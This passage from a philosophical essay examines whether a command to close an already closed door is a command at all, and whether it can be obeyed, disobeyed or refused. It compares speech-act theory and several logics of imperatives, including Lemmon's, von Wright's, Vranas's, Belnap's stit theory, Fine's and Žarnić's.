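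Mastop therefore treats it as advice given from the point of view of an earlier time, when the person could still have stayed at home. This explains why the same form can be about the future. A Dutch speaker can use it to tell a friend who has just cancelled next week's holiday that they should have gone, because the choice is already in the past. The assumption that the person did not do as advised comes from the past tense, which here marks something contrary to fact. Ordinary imperatives such as "Stay at home" do not carry this assumption, so the Dutch examples give no reason to think that the imperative form itself presupposes that the state is absent.

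### What the act of commanding adds

If a teacher says "Be quiet" to a single silent pupil, the pupil may reply, "But I wasn't talking!" "Be quiet" has no verb of change, and the imperative form does not presuppose noise. The pupil still hears an accusation, because teachers do not normally single out silent pupils for this command. Nobody feels accused by a library sign with the same words, because whoever put it up did not know who would read it.

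In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle gives two "preparatory conditions" for a request, which concerns a future act by the hearer. First, the hearer must be able to do the act, and the speaker must believe this. Second, it must not be obvious to both of them that the hearer will do it anyway. An order also requires that the speaker have authority over the hearer.

A speaker who wrongly believes that the door is open and asks the hearer to close it does not break the second condition, because nothing about the door is obvious to both people. Whether the speaker breaks the first condition depends on whether "able" includes having the opportunity, since the hearer knows how to close doors but cannot close this one now. On the state reading, ability may not be a problem, but the request is pointless because it makes no difference to the door.

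Searle called an act defective if the speaker had performed it although one of its conditions was not met. J. L. Austin had earlier drawn a different distinction in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). An insincere promise is still a promise, which Austin called an abuse of the procedure. In a misfire, by contrast, the speaker says the right words but the act does not come off. Austin's examples of misfires include saying "I appoint you" to someone who already has the post. This looks very much like telling someone to close a closed door, and it suggests an argument that the speaker has not given a command:

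1. "Close the door" presupposes that the door is open.
2. The door is closed.
3. If a command presupposes something false, the speaker has not really given it.
4. Therefore, the speaker has not given a command.

The first premise is true only in a weak sense. Speakers normally assume that the door is open, but not when they obviously don't know whether it is, and the state reading does not require this assumption. The second premise is a fact about the door. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and there are good reasons to reject it.

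One problem with the view that a false presupposition means no command was given is that the same view would be implausible for questions. The notes on presupposition discuss a parent who asks, "Where did you hide the cookies you stole?" An innocent child can reject the question by denying the theft, but the parent has still asked a question, even if an unfair one. Similarly, someone told to close a door can correct the speaker by saying "It's already closed" without implying that there was no command.

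The way people report commands also suggests that a command can be given when the state it calls for already exists. A sailor can say "The captain ordered me to close the hatch, but it was already closed", and nobody would find this contradictory. "He sold me the house, but it wasn't his to sell" is much more doubtful, and a lawyer would want to say that he only purported to sell it. Austin's example of the appointment is closer to the sale, because appointing people means giving them a post, and they cannot receive one they already have. Commanding people means telling them what to do, which the captain did whether or not the hatch was open.

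The third premise would also make it hard to know whether anyone had given an order. Suppose the captain gives the order by radio and an officer writes it in the log before the sailor reaches the hatch. If the premise were true, the officer could not know whether the entry was correct until the sailor had checked the hatch.

It seems better to say that the captain gave a defective order than that the captain gave none. The sailor understands who is to act, which hatch is meant and that it should end up closed. If the hatch swings open a moment later, the sailor will probably close it without waiting to be told again. A defender of the argument could say that the log records only the captain's words, and that the captain merely tried to give an order. The word "order" can be used that way, but that use leaves out what the sailor understood.

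The argument is stronger for the room with an open archway and no door. Austin compared "John's children are bald", said of a man without children, to a contract that is void because the thing it concerns does not exist. Someone might say the same of "Close the door" where there is no door, because the hearer cannot identify what to close. When there is a door and it is already closed, the hearer can identify it.

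### When the hearer can see the door

If someone in the garden calls "Close the kitchen window!", a person upstairs will usually conclude that the window is open, even if they had not thought about it before. This is accommodation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a change in the hearer's knowledge to fit what the speaker presupposes. The hearer accommodates because they know nothing to the contrary and the person in the garden can probably see the window.

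Accommodation fails if the hearer is in the kitchen looking at a closed window. The hearer cannot come to believe that it is open just because the speaker assumes so. The hearer can learn only that the speaker thinks it is open, or that the hearer has misunderstood the command.

Someone told to close a window that already looks closed has sometimes misunderstood the command. The speaker may mean a different window, or may not count a window as closed until the catch is fastened. In the second case, the hearer can accept that the window is open in the speaker's stricter sense, and fasten it. If neither explanation fits, the speaker is probably mistaken, and the hearer can correct the mistake by saying "It's already closed."

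The hearer also has to consider how much the speaker could know. Simons suggests that people prefer not to think that others are making unfounded assumptions, which is why the stranger with the pencil does not feel accused of having smoked. If the bank manager phones from home and can't know whether the vault door is open, the night guard can reasonably take "Close the vault door" to mean "Make sure it's closed". If the manager has just seen a warning light for that door, the same words express a belief that it is open. A guard who doesn't know about the light can't tell which the manager means, and may need to ask why the manager is calling.

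## How logics of commands classify the case

A logic of commands should be able to classify what happened, whatever the guard tells the manager. Several logicians have developed systems that describe changes, acts or choices in enough detail to classify the case of a door that was closed all along. They classify it differently, and two examples help to show why.

In both cases, somebody says "Close the door" a minute before noon, when the door is already closed, and it is still closed at noon. On the calm day, nothing pushes against the door and the addressee leaves it alone. On the windy day, the latch is broken and the wind would blow the door open, but the addressee leans on it until noon.

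The simplest systems treat the two days alike. In a logic of fulfilment, as Charlow calls it in *Imperative Statics and Dynamics*, a command is fulfilled if and only if the descriptive sentence paired with it is true. If that sentence is "The door is closed", the command is fulfilled on both days, whether the addressee leaned on the door or ignored it. A logic that takes the addressee into account needs a richer account of what a command requires.

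### Lemmon's table of changes

E. J. Lemmon proposed in 1965 that commands require changes. In his notation, which Žarnić sets out, (A/B) describes a change from A to B, much like von Wright's T, and !(A/B) is the command to bring it about. The command counts as obeyed if A holds first and B holds next, and as disobeyed in every other case.

Lemmon also distinguished two negations of such a command. The first, !(A/¬B), has the same starting state but the opposite result. The second, !¬(A/B), is a command to do anything except change A to B. When the change is from open to closed, the first amounts to "Leave the door open" and the second to "Do anything but close the door".

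| First | Next | "Close the door" | "Leave the door open" | "Do anything but close the door" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed | Obeyed | Disobeyed | Disobeyed |
| Open | Open | Disobeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Closed | Closed | Disobeyed | Disobeyed | Obeyed |
| Closed | Open | Disobeyed | Disobeyed | Obeyed |

The calm day and the windy day both belong in the third row, so the addressee has disobeyed "Close the door" on each. They would also have disobeyed "Leave the door open". That is awkward because Žarnić treats this kind of negation as the ordinary one, on which "Do not open the door" requires the hearer to keep the door closed. Someone beside a closed door would therefore disobey a command and its ordinary negation at the same time.

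The table also puts someone who leaves a closed door alone in the same class as someone who opens it and someone who refuses to close an open one. But if a draught shuts an open door while the addressee watches, the command counts as obeyed, because the table does not record who acts.

One could defend Lemmon by treating "disobeyed" as a technical label meaning only that the change did not happen. The verdict is then correct, since the door did not go from open to closed. But it no longer supports the stricter listener's accusation of disobedience, because that accusation is about the addressee.

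### Von Wright's condition of application

Von Wright's condition of application requires an opportunity to do the commanded act, so he avoids Lemmon's verdict. According to *The Analysis of Norms*, a command to close a door applies only if the door is open and is not about to close by itself. The door is closed on both days, so the condition is not met.

The addressee does have other opportunities on the two days. They can open the door or leave it closed on the calm day, and keep it closed or let it open on the windy day. Leaning on the door is an act, but it would carry out a different command, "Keep the door closed".

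The condition also distinguishes a closed door from one jammed open, whereas Roberts's formula held in both cases. The jammed door is open and will not close by itself, so the command to close it applies, and the addressee lacks only the ability to carry it out.

It is still true on both days that the addressee did not close the door. *The Logic of Action* explains why this need not count against them by distinguishing two kinds of negation. The external negation of an act says only that the agent does not do it on that occasion. If the agent has all the relevant abilities, exactly one of von Wright's eight acts and forbearances must occur, so not closing the door is equivalent to doing one of the other seven. With p for "the door is closed":

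¬d(¬pTp) is equivalent to d(pTp) ∨ d(pT¬p) ∨ d(¬pT¬p) ∨ f(pTp) ∨ f(pT¬p) ∨ f(¬pTp) ∨ f(¬pT¬p)

The internal negation is true when the agent did the opposite under the same conditions. The opposite of closing an open door is forbearing to close it, f(¬pTp), which is only one of the seven possibilities. On the calm day the addressee leaves the door closed, f(pT¬p), and on the windy day they keep it closed, d(pTp). So on both days the external negation is true, because the addressee has not closed the door, and the internal negation is false, because they have not forborne to close it.

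Lemmon's rule counts six of the seven ways of not closing the door as disobedience. The exception is letting an open door close by itself, f(¬pT¬p), because the door then goes from open to closed. It seems more reasonable to reserve "disobedience" for the internal negation, since people normally blame someone for not closing a door only if it was open. On that view, someone told to close a door that is already closed neither obeys nor disobeys, though von Wright does not draw this conclusion.

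### Vranas's pairs of propositions

Vranas's framework can accommodate both Lemmon's verdict and von Wright's. It treats a prescription as an ordered pair of propositions that cannot both be true. The prescription is satisfied if the first, its satisfaction proposition S, is true; violated if the second, its violation proposition V, is true; and avoided if both are false. When S and V are contradictories, one of them must be true, so the prescription cannot be avoided, and Vranas calls it unconditional.

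"Close the door" could express at least four such pairs:

- **Let it be closed.** S is that the door is closed at noon, and V is that it is not. This prescription is satisfied on both days.
- **Perform a closing.** S is that the addressee closes the door by noon, and V is that they do not. This is violated on both days.
- **Close it if it is open.** S is that the door is open and the addressee closes it, and V is that the door is open and they do not. This is avoided on both days.
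- **Make it be closed.** S is that the addressee takes steps to have the door closed at noon, and V is that they do not. This is violated on the calm day and satisfied on the windy day.

The last of these relies on a distinction Vranas draws using "Be here at lunch". "Let it be the case that you are here at lunch" is satisfied even if someone carries you here against your will. "Make it the case that you are here at lunch" is satisfied if and only if you take steps to be here. Of the four prescriptions, only "Make it be closed" receives different verdicts on the two days.

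Lemmon's verdict on the closed door matches "Perform a closing", and von Wright's matches "Close it if it is open". In Vranas's framework, they disagree about which prescription the words express, which the framework does not settle. But what speakers usually want counts against "Perform a closing". A speaker who learns that the door was closed all along is normally content, and would not be if the command had been violated.

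Vranas supports the third value by comparing commands with bets. Suppose someone bets that you will marry a certain man, on condition that he proposes. If he never proposes, the bettor neither wins nor loses. Someone who instead bets that the material conditional "If he proposes, you will marry him" is true wins, because a material conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. Similarly, a bet that the addressee will close the door, on condition that it is open, would be neither won nor lost on either day.

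The third value also removes the problem with Lemmon's negation. Vranas negates a prescription by swapping S and V, so if a prescription is avoided, its negation is too. When the door is closed, the addressee violates neither "If the door is open, close it" nor "If the door is open, don't close it".

Even if "Let it be closed" is satisfied, we can still ask who satisfied it. Vranas's basic notion of satisfaction involves no person or time, but he also defines one that does. A person satisfies a prescription at a given time if that person makes its satisfaction proposition true at that time. "Let 2+2 be 4" is satisfied in the basic sense, although nobody ever satisfies it. The calm day seems similar, because the door is closed at noon but the addressee does nothing to make it so. On the windy day, the addressee arguably makes the proposition true by leaning on the door.

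### Whether "satisfied" and "avoided" make a difference

The philosopher Michael Dummett argued in 1959 that the difference between satisfying a conditional command and avoiding it is "void of significance". In either case, the addressee is not liable to punishment and has no right to a reward. If Dummett is right, it matters little whether a command to close a closed door is satisfied or avoided.

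Vranas replies that without this difference we could not tell some obviously different commands apart. One of his examples is a command to close the window at noon if it is raining then. The other is a command that there be no rain at noon unless you close the window then:

| At noon | "If it rains, close the window" | "If you don't close the window, let it not rain" |
|---|---|---|
| It rains and you close the window | Satisfied | Avoided |
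| It rains and you don't close it | Violated | Violated |
| It doesn't rain and you close it | Avoided | Avoided |
| It doesn't rain and you don't close it | Avoided | Satisfied |

The two commands are violated in exactly the same circumstances. If satisfaction and avoidance were the same, the commands would have the same content, even though one is about what to do with the window and the other is about the weather.

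Dummett also discussed "If you go out, wear your coat". He held that you satisfy this command if you can't find your coat and stay in in order to comply, and that the command means the same as "Don't go out without wearing your coat". Vranas answers that you have then complied only in the sense of not violating it. The two commands also seem to differ if you stay at home with your coat on. You have then satisfied "Don't go out without wearing your coat", but it seems wrong to say that you have satisfied "If you go out, wear your coat".

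These replies show that logic needs the distinction, but Dummett's point about consequences has some force for the closed door. "If it rains, close the window" is avoided when it doesn't rain, whether or not the window is closed. "If the door is open, close it" is avoided only when the door is closed, which is what the speaker wanted. So as long as the door stays closed, those who call the command avoided and those who call it satisfied agree that the speaker has a closed door and that nobody is to blame. They might still disagree about a reward, such as the biscuit promised to a child for doing as she is told. Both disagree more seriously with anyone who calls the command violated.

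### Seeing to it that the door is closed

Another group of logicians analyses commands in terms of choices, using a theory nicknamed "stit", for "sees to it that". Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, argues that an imperative's content must always be something an agent does, and that "the agent sees to it that Q" can express any such content. "Close the door" then means roughly "See to it that the door is closed".

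Belnap pictures time as a tree. The past is a single trunk, and the branches are the different ways in which things could still go. A choice by an agent rules out some of the branches, though it may leave several open, since agents do not control everything. An agent sees to it that Q at a moment m if there was an earlier moment of choice that meets two conditions:

1. Q holds at the time of m on every branch that the agent's choice left open.
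2. Q might have failed to hold at that time on some branch that was still possible when the agent chose.

The first condition is that the choice guaranteed Q, and the second is that Q was not guaranteed regardless of the choice. Nobody can see to it that 2+2 is 4, because that is true whatever anyone chooses.

On the windy day, the addressee can lean on the door or let it go. If they are strong enough, leaning guarantees that the door is closed at noon, and letting go would allow it to open. Both conditions hold, so by leaning the addressee sees to it that the door is closed.

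On the calm day, whether the addressee sees to it that the door is closed depends on what else they could have done. Suppose their only choice just before noon is between leaving the door alone and opening it. Leaving it alone guarantees that it is closed at noon, and opening it would make it open. Both conditions hold again, so the addressee sees to it that the door is closed by not opening it. If they could not open it, the door would be closed whatever they chose, so they do not see to it that it is closed. If somebody else could open it, leaving it alone does not guarantee that it stays closed, so the first condition fails.

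This result will surprise anyone who thinks that complying takes effort. It arises because Belnap deliberately leaves out the agent's intentions and does not require a change. He criticises von Wright for failing to separate agency from change. Žarnić (2011), in *Dynamic Models in Imperative Logic*, explains the contrast by comparing what happens when the agent acts with what would have happened if the agent had not interfered. For von Wright, an act must produce something that would not have come about without the agent. On the calm day, the door would have stayed closed anyway, so on his view the addressee contributed nothing. Belnap's second condition also counts the addressee's own alternatives, including opening the door.

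The choice that guarantees the result can come before the command. Suppose a guard shuts a vault at six, and a time lock keeps it shut until morning. At midnight the manager calls and says "Close the vault". By Belnap's definition, the guard is seeing to it that the vault is closed, because the guard's choice at six guaranteed it. If the manager had shut the vault instead, the guard would not be seeing to it. Belnap also describes a "deliberative" version of the theory, which considers only the agent's choice at the present moment. By that version, the guard is not seeing to it at midnight, no matter who shut the vault, because it is already settled that the vault is closed.

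An older logic, which Brian Chellas published in 1971, has no such requirement. Žarnić shows that in this logic, whatever is already settled is also commanded. Chellas represents a command by the set of still-possible futures that comply with it. If the door is closed in every future that is still possible, it is closed in every future that complies. Žarnić finds this somewhat Stoic, as if people ought to desire what they cannot avoid, and asks whether this principle belongs to logic or to ethics.

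All these verdicts assume that the command is to see to it that the door *is* closed. If the command means "See to it that the door goes from open to closed", nobody complies on either day, because that change never happens. Stit theory makes the difference between the state reading and the change reading precise, but it does not determine which reading is correct.

### Whether doing nothing can comply

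Fine starts from actions rather than states of the door. Each command has actions that comply with it and actions that contravene it, much as a statement has facts that make it true or false. Compliance has to be exact, so the action must contain nothing irrelevant to the command. Closing the door and watering the plants does not comply exactly with "Close the door", though the part that consists of closing the door does.

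On the windy day, the addressee leans on the door, which is an action but doesn't close it. On the calm day, they do nothing. Fine's formal language includes a "null action" and a symbol, ⊤!, for the command that the null action complies with. But "Close the door" can hardly be that command, because then a person who did nothing in front of an open door would have complied with it.

Doing nothing fits better into Fine's account of conditional commands, where plans take the place of actions. A plan assigns actions to situations. A plan to take an umbrella in the rain complies with "Take an umbrella if it rains", and a plan to go without one in the rain contravenes it. A plan to close the door where it is open complies with "Close the door if it is open". If a plan must cover every situation, the null action is the obvious one to assign when the door is already closed.

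So a person's plan can comply with a command to close the door even if the person never closes it. Two people might each leave a closed door alone, although only one would have closed it if it had been open. Only that person's plan complies, but a speaker who can see only the door and their behaviour cannot tell which person that is.

Fine also discusses commands to do something that is already part of the situation, such as "Go to the meeting if you go". Fine allows these commands, rather than banning them as ill-formed, because of a puzzle about a criminal who is instructed to kill his rival gently if he kills her. Killing gently includes killing, so the instruction is partly an instruction to kill her if he kills her, and there seems to be no clean way to separate out the gentleness. Fine regards such commands as harmless because they require nothing more of the agent once the thing is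 done. The closed door is slightly different, since a draught may have closed it without the addressee doing anything, but the same remark seems to apply, because a person who is told to close a door and finds it closed has nothing left to do.

### When the addressee does not know how things stand

In Žarnić's account, when all goes well, a hearer told "Shut the door" comes to believe that the door is not shut and will not be unless she shuts it, and she starts to want it shut. Those beliefs match von Wright's condition of application, and a hearer who is looking at a closed door cannot form them.

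The formal system in Žarnić's earlier paper represents the hearer by the changes that she regards as possible and permitted, and a command crosses out every change that does not fit it. If she already knows that the door is closed, every change on her list starts with a closed door, so "Close the door" crosses out all of them and leaves her nothing she is permitted to do. Žarnić analyses "Make sure that the door is closed" as "Close it if it is open, and keep it closed if it is closed", which allows her to leave the door as it is. But even this command fails if she thinks that the door will inevitably be closed. Belnap similarly denies that anyone can see to what is already guaranteed.

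Žarnić designed this system to solve the puzzle about the window that someone must close if it is open but must not keep closed. Lemmon's logic cannot solve it. If an order to close the window and an order to open it are both in force, Lemmon's rules allow one to derive an order to make both changes at once. That would require the window to be both open and closed at the start. Since anything follows from a contradiction, every order would then be in force.

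In Žarnić's system, an action is obligatory if every way of doing it is permitted and no way of doing its opposite is. The opposite of an action has the same starting state but the contrary result, so the opposite of closing an open window is leaving it open. If the only permitted changes are from open to closed and from closed to open, then closing the window and opening it are both obligatory. These obligations don't contradict each other, because the actions start from different states. But both hold only while the hearer does not know whether the window is open, because once she knows, only one of the actions remains possible for her.

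A hearer who does not know whether the window is open has two obligations and can fulfil only one of them, so Žarnić thinks she must also find out. This further obligation arises whenever the starting state is uncertain and at least one possible starting state makes some action obligatory. "Close the door if it is open" meets these conditions when the hearer does not know whether the door is open. So a guard who is at the other end of the building when the manager phones would have to go and check the vault.

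That seems right for the guard, but how much a person needs to find out depends on the means available. Someone told to close a door in a dark room can obey without learning whether it was open, because pushing it until it clicks closes an open door and does no harm to a closed one. If a single button opens a closed shutter and closes an open one, someone told to close the shutter does need to know, because pressing the button when the shutter is already closed would open it. But the same button would let someone comply with Žarnić's pair of orders, to close the shutter if it is open and open it if it is closed, without looking.

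Fine distinguishes two interpretations of a condition, and only the objective one supports a duty to look. On the objective interpretation, "if it is open" is about whether the door is open, and on the subjective interpretation, it is about whether the addressee is aware that it is. Fine imagines being told to thank the gods if the Continuum Hypothesis, an undecided question about infinite sets, is true. Such a command is of little use to someone who has no way of knowing whether the hypothesis is true. If the guard's order depends only on what the guard is aware of, it requires nothing until the guard is aware that the door is open, so the duty to go and look must come from elsewhere, such as the guard's job.

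Žarnić's solution also loses a distinction in von Wright's puzzle. In Žarnić's system, forbidding someone to keep a window closed is the same as ordering them to open it, but von Wright meant only that they must not stop it from opening. The caretaker from the earlier example, who must not hold a smoke vent shut when the fire alarm opens it, does nothing wrong by leaving the vent closed when there is no alarm. Žarnić's system would require the caretaker to open the vent, because it represents a change from closed to closed the same way whether or not somebody is holding the vent shut.

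### The verdicts compared

In the table, "stated" means the logician's own rule or example covers the case directly, and "inferred" means the verdict comes from applying their definitions to the door.

| Account, and what the command asks for | Calm day | Windy day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic of fulfilment (Charlow): the door is closed | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Inferred |
| Lemmon: a change from open to closed | Disobeyed | Disobeyed | Stated |
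| Von Wright: the act of closing | Condition of application fails | Condition of application fails | Stated |
| Von Wright: whether the addressee forbore to close it | No | No | Inferred |
| Vranas: let it be closed | Satisfied | Satisfied | Inferred |
| Vranas: perform a closing | Violated | Violated | Inferred |
| Vranas: close it if it is open | Avoided | Avoided | Inferred |
| Vranas: make it be closed | Violated | Satisfied | Inferred |
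| Belnap: see to it that the door is closed | Done, if the addressee could have opened it and nobody else could | Done | Inferred |
| Fine: the action of closing | No complying action | No complying action | Inferred |
| Fine: a plan to close it if it is open | Depends on the addressee's plan | Depends on the addressee's plan | Inferred |
| Žarnić: close it, said to someone who knows it is closed | Nothing is permitted | Nothing is permitted | Inferred |
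| Žarnić: make sure it is closed | Staying closed is permitted, unless it is inevitable | Staying closed is permitted | Inferred |

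## Obeying, disobeying and refusing as things an agent does

Most of the logicians' verdicts would be the same if the addressee had never heard the command. Obeying a command, however, involves knowing about it and acting on it, so a command can be satisfied without anyone obeying it. For example, someone wearing headphones who leans on a door until noon to keep out the wind satisfies "Let the door be closed" without knowing that anybody has spoken.

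### Doing what someone says because they say it

Someone who was already leaving when somebody shouted "Get out!" is in much the same position. Vranas draws here on the philosopher Jonathan Harrison. Other writers had responded to such examples by distinguishing two kinds of satisfaction, a distinction Vranas thinks unnecessary. But even if the shouter gets what they want because they only want the person to leave, the person has not obeyed.

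Harrison also used the idea of obedience to object to the view, which Vranas holds, that prescriptions exist even if nobody ever issues them. If that were so, Harrison argued, everyone would spend every moment obeying or disobeying an infinite number of commands that nobody had given. He said that he was in fact neither obeying nor disobeying the command "Sit in your chair". Vranas replies that people either sit in their chairs or don't, so the command is satisfied or violated even if nobody intentionally obeys or disobeys it.

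Vallicella makes the same point in *Notes on Anarchism I* while discussing the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff. Doing what another person says counts as obeying only if one does it because that person said so.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew a similar distinction for reasons in general. People conform to a reason if they do what it is a reason to do, and comply with it if they also do it for that reason. Hass's *The Methods of Normativity* (2017) gives the example of a driver who stops at a red light because a passenger asks him to. The driver conforms to the law but complies only with the passenger's wish. Complying in Raz's sense is close to obeying. It is narrower than the everyday sense, in which people comply with a rule if they do what it requires, whatever their reasons.

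According to Heuer's *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (2023), Raz saw nothing wrong with merely conforming to a reason, because a reason to do something is not automatically a reason to do it for that reason. Acting for the reason can even be self-defeating. If your friends are throwing you a surprise party, that is a reason to go, but you can't go for that reason without spoiling the surprise.

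On Raz's analysis, a promise or an order is both a reason to do something and a reason not to be guided by certain other reasons. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch, you should not break the promise because you are a bit tired or because your neighbour is having a nice brunch. But Heuer observes that if you do keep the promise, it doesn't matter why. If orders work the same way, a soldier who is told to keep a gate closed, and does so only because he is too lazy to open it, has done nothing wrong, even though he has not obeyed.

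Hass reads Raz differently, as requiring people to follow binding rules because they are the rules. Hass argues that this requirement is incoherent because nobody can separate one kind of reason from all the others and act on it alone. For example, readers can't understand Kipling's "The White Man's Burden" as a work of art if they ignore what is morally wrong with it.

Even if Hass is right about this, people can still obey, because the command does not have to be their only reason. A girl who closes a door because her father told her to, and also because she is cold, has obeyed him.

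### Whether anyone can obey the command

If obeying means acting because of the command, there seems to be a simple argument that nobody can obey a command to close a closed door:

1. To obey a command is to bring about what the speaker asked for, because the speaker commanded it.
2. The door was closed before the speaker gave the command.
3. So nothing the addressee did after the command brought it about that the door was closed.
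4. Therefore, the addressee did not obey.

The "Get out!" example supports the "because" part, but it is less clear that obeying always involves bringing something about. A child who is already standing still when a photographer says "Stand still!" obeys by staying still.

The door was closed before the command, but it might not be closed at noon. If the wind would blow it open and the addressee leans on it because of the command, the addressee keeps it closed. The conclusion that the addressee brought nothing about is therefore false on the windy day.

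It can be false on a calm day too. Suppose Ruth is about to open the back door for the cat when her mother calls from upstairs, "Close the back door!" The door is already closed, and Ruth leaves it closed because of the command. In *Act and Ability*, von Wright allows that forbearances have results just as acts do, and one of his examples is a window remaining closed because someone forbears to open it. Ruth's door likewise stays closed as a result of her forbearance, so on the keeping reading she has obeyed.

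If Ruth did not intend to open the door, she might leave it closed without the command making any difference. She would then be like the person who was leaving anyway, and it would be wrong to say she had obeyed.

One could object that Ruth's mother said "Close", not "Keep closed", and that Ruth did not close anything. If her mother wanted the door to go from open to closed, Ruth has only respected the wish behind the command. But if her mother just wanted the heat to stay in, it seems pedantic to deny that Ruth did as she was told.

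Ruth could see the door, but her brother Tom is in the living room when he hears the same command. He gets up, goes to the back door and finds it closed. Heuer notes that people can be guided by a reason even if their action fails, but that they act for it only if the action succeeds. Tom was guided by the command from the moment he stood up, but he never closed the door, so he cannot have closed it for that reason.

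Tom may still have tried to obey. According to *Act and Ability*, it is a contradiction to say "I try although I know that I shall fail". So Tom could try to close the door while he thought it might be open, but not once he had seen that it was closed. If his mother meant "Make sure the back door is closed", he obeyed, because he went and checked on her instruction.

Tom's case also bears on whether the child who was promised a biscuit for doing as she was told should get it. If the parent wants to reward willingness to obey, a child who gets up to close the door and finds it already closed has a better claim to the biscuit than one who ignores the command, even though the door is closed in both cases.

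The argument that nobody can obey a command to close a closed door fails if the command means "keep the door closed" or "make sure the door is closed". It is more convincing if the command means "change the door from open to closed", but even then it assumes that the addressee won't open the door first.

### Whether anyone can disobey it

There is a similar argument about disobedience:

1. To disobey a command to do something is to leave it undone when there is an opportunity to do it.
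2. Nobody has an opportunity to close a closed door.
3. Therefore, nobody can disobey a command to close a closed door.

Von Wright uses "forbearing" to mean leaving something undone when one could do it, and *Act and Ability* describes several strengths of forbearing. In the weakest sense, people forbear anything they can do but don't, even if they are unaware of the opportunity. In a stronger sense, they know they could do it, and in a still stronger sense, they decide not to. In the strongest sense, they also feel tempted to do it.

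Disobedience seems to require at least knowing about the opportunity, since someone who is told to close a door and doesn't notice that it is open is careless rather than disobedient. But every kind of forbearing requires an opportunity, whether or not the person knows about it. This requirement matters a great deal in the case of three people who hear "Close the door" when it is already closed.

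Kate sees that the door is closed and goes on reading. She has no opportunity to close a door that is already closed, so she doesn't forbear to close it even in the weakest sense. The stricter listener is therefore wrong to say that she disobeyed.

Sam is told to close a door that is already closed, and he opens it in defiance and walks away. He had no opportunity to close it when he heard the command, but he could have left it closed. If the speaker wanted it to stay closed, Sam disobeyed by opening it. If the speaker wanted it to go from open to closed, opening it was not yet disobedience, but it gave Sam a chance to close it. He then deliberately left it open by walking away. The argument that nobody can disobey such a command overlooks that people can create opportunities they lack.

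Paul is in the next room, thinks the door is open and has resolved not to close it. When he comes in, he finds it closed. He made the decision that the stronger kinds of forbearing involve, but he had no opportunity to carry it out. *Act and Ability* describes a person who shoots at somebody at the moment the victim dies of a stroke. The shooter has not committed murder, although he may have attempted it. Paul has not disobeyed either, and it would be a stretch to say he even attempted to, since he only stayed where he was. If he also shouted "Close it yourself!", the person who gave the command can blame him for being rude.

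It would be different if the door had been open at first and a draught had closed it while Paul sat in the next room. Von Wright says that if someone else opens a window I have been forbearing to open, I lose the opportunity to go on forbearing, but I was forbearing until then. Likewise, Paul was forbearing to close the door until the draught closed it. If the command was to close it immediately, he had already disobeyed, but if he had until noon and the draught came at half past eleven, he had only put it off.

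Tom and Paul each found the door already closed, so neither of them closed it. A parent who knew what each had intended would probably praise Tom and scold Paul. The praise and scolding would be for their attitudes, since Tom did not close the door and Paul did not pass up a chance to close it.

### Opening the door in order to close it

An addressee who wants to follow the command literally could open the closed door and close it again. According to *The Logic of Action*, nobody can do both on the same occasion, so this takes at least three moments.

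If we compare only the first and last of these moments, the door is closed at both, so by this test opening and then closing it is no different from leaving it alone. If we compare the middle moment with the last, the door goes from open to closed, so the addressee has closed it. The result depends on which moments we compare, and the test doesn't specify which to use.

A test based on BECOME requires only a stretch of time that begins with the door open and ends with it closed. There is one after the command, so the door became closed and the addressee closed it. People can therefore obey the command even on the change reading. Von Wright was right that nobody can close a closed door, but that only rules out closing it as the very next action, and somebody with a few seconds to spare can open it first and then close it.

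That causes a problem for Kate, who went on reading. If she could have opened the door and closed it again, she failed to do something she had time to do, and on the change reading she may have disobeyed. The best reply is that a command to do something does not normally require people to create the opportunity for it. For example, firefighters who arrive after a fire has gone out do not have to light another one. This fits von Wright's condition of application, because the command then applies only if the opportunity already exists.

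The speaker's purpose explains why that reply is usually right and when it isn't. If the speaker wants the door closed to keep out the cold, opening it to close it again defeats that purpose by letting cold air in. A teenager who is told to close a door that is already closed, and who opens it and slams it, has closed it because of the command, but parents wouldn't regard this as good behaviour.

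In a drill, however, the officer wants the crew to practise closing a watertight door, which they can't do if it is already closed. The officer, the engineer testing a fire door and someone demonstrating a new door closer all want somebody to open the door first.

The case is different if the latch did not catch. The door is in its frame but will swing open if anyone leans on it, and the easiest fix may be to open it a little and shut it firmly. The speaker doesn't want that movement for its own sake. The door is not yet closed in the sense the speaker cares about, so the command was not already satisfied.

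Sometimes the speaker doesn't care about the door. In *Linguistic Acts*, Alston (1964) imagines asking someone to open the front door, knowing that it is already open, just to get them out of the kitchen for a moment. The speaker gets what they want when the hearer walks to the door. Closing the door and opening it again would at most keep the hearer out of the kitchen a little longer.

### Refusing what cannot be done

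People can refuse to do something impossible if they don't know that it is impossible. Refusing suggests that the matter is up to them, which is why "I refuse to jump to the moon" sounds like a joke. But *Act and Ability* describes a man on the bank of a river that is too wide for him to swim across. If he can swim and isn't certain that he will fail, he can try to cross, and he can also forbear to try by staying on the bank, just as he would if he were able to swim across and chose not to. If somebody ordered him to cross, he could refuse without knowing that the order was impossible to carry out.

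Paul could likewise call "I won't!" from the next room before finding out that the door is closed, and it seems right to say that he refused. Alston argues that a speaker who mistakenly thinks a door is closed can still ask someone to open it. The hearer would reply with something like "How can I? The door is already open", which presupposes that the speaker has made a request, rather than "You're not making any request". If a mistaken speaker can make a request, a mistaken hearer can presumably refuse one.

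Refusing is therefore different from disobeying. Paul refuses a command that he has no opportunity to disobey. Someone else, told to close an open door, might say "Of course" and then leave it open, which is disobeying without refusing.

The choice of words matters more when the hearer can see that the door is closed. Alston holds that people who ask someone to open a door take responsibility for four things: that the context picks out a particular door, that it isn't open, that the hearer can open it, and that they have an interest in getting it open. They are responsible as an official spokesman is for the accuracy of a statement, so others can hold them to account if one of these things turns out to be false, whether or not they brought it about. Each of the four has a matching complaint, such as "The door is already open" or "You don't care whether the door is open or not."

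Applied to closing a door, this helps to explain how three short replies differ:

| Reply | What the speaker is likely to conclude | What the speaker may do next |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't" | The door is open and the hearer is unwilling to close it | Argue, threaten or ask someone else |
| "I can't" | The door is open and something prevents the hearer from closing it | Offer help or ask what is wrong |
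| "It's already closed" | There is nothing left to close, unless the speaker meant something else | Drop the matter, or explain what they meant |

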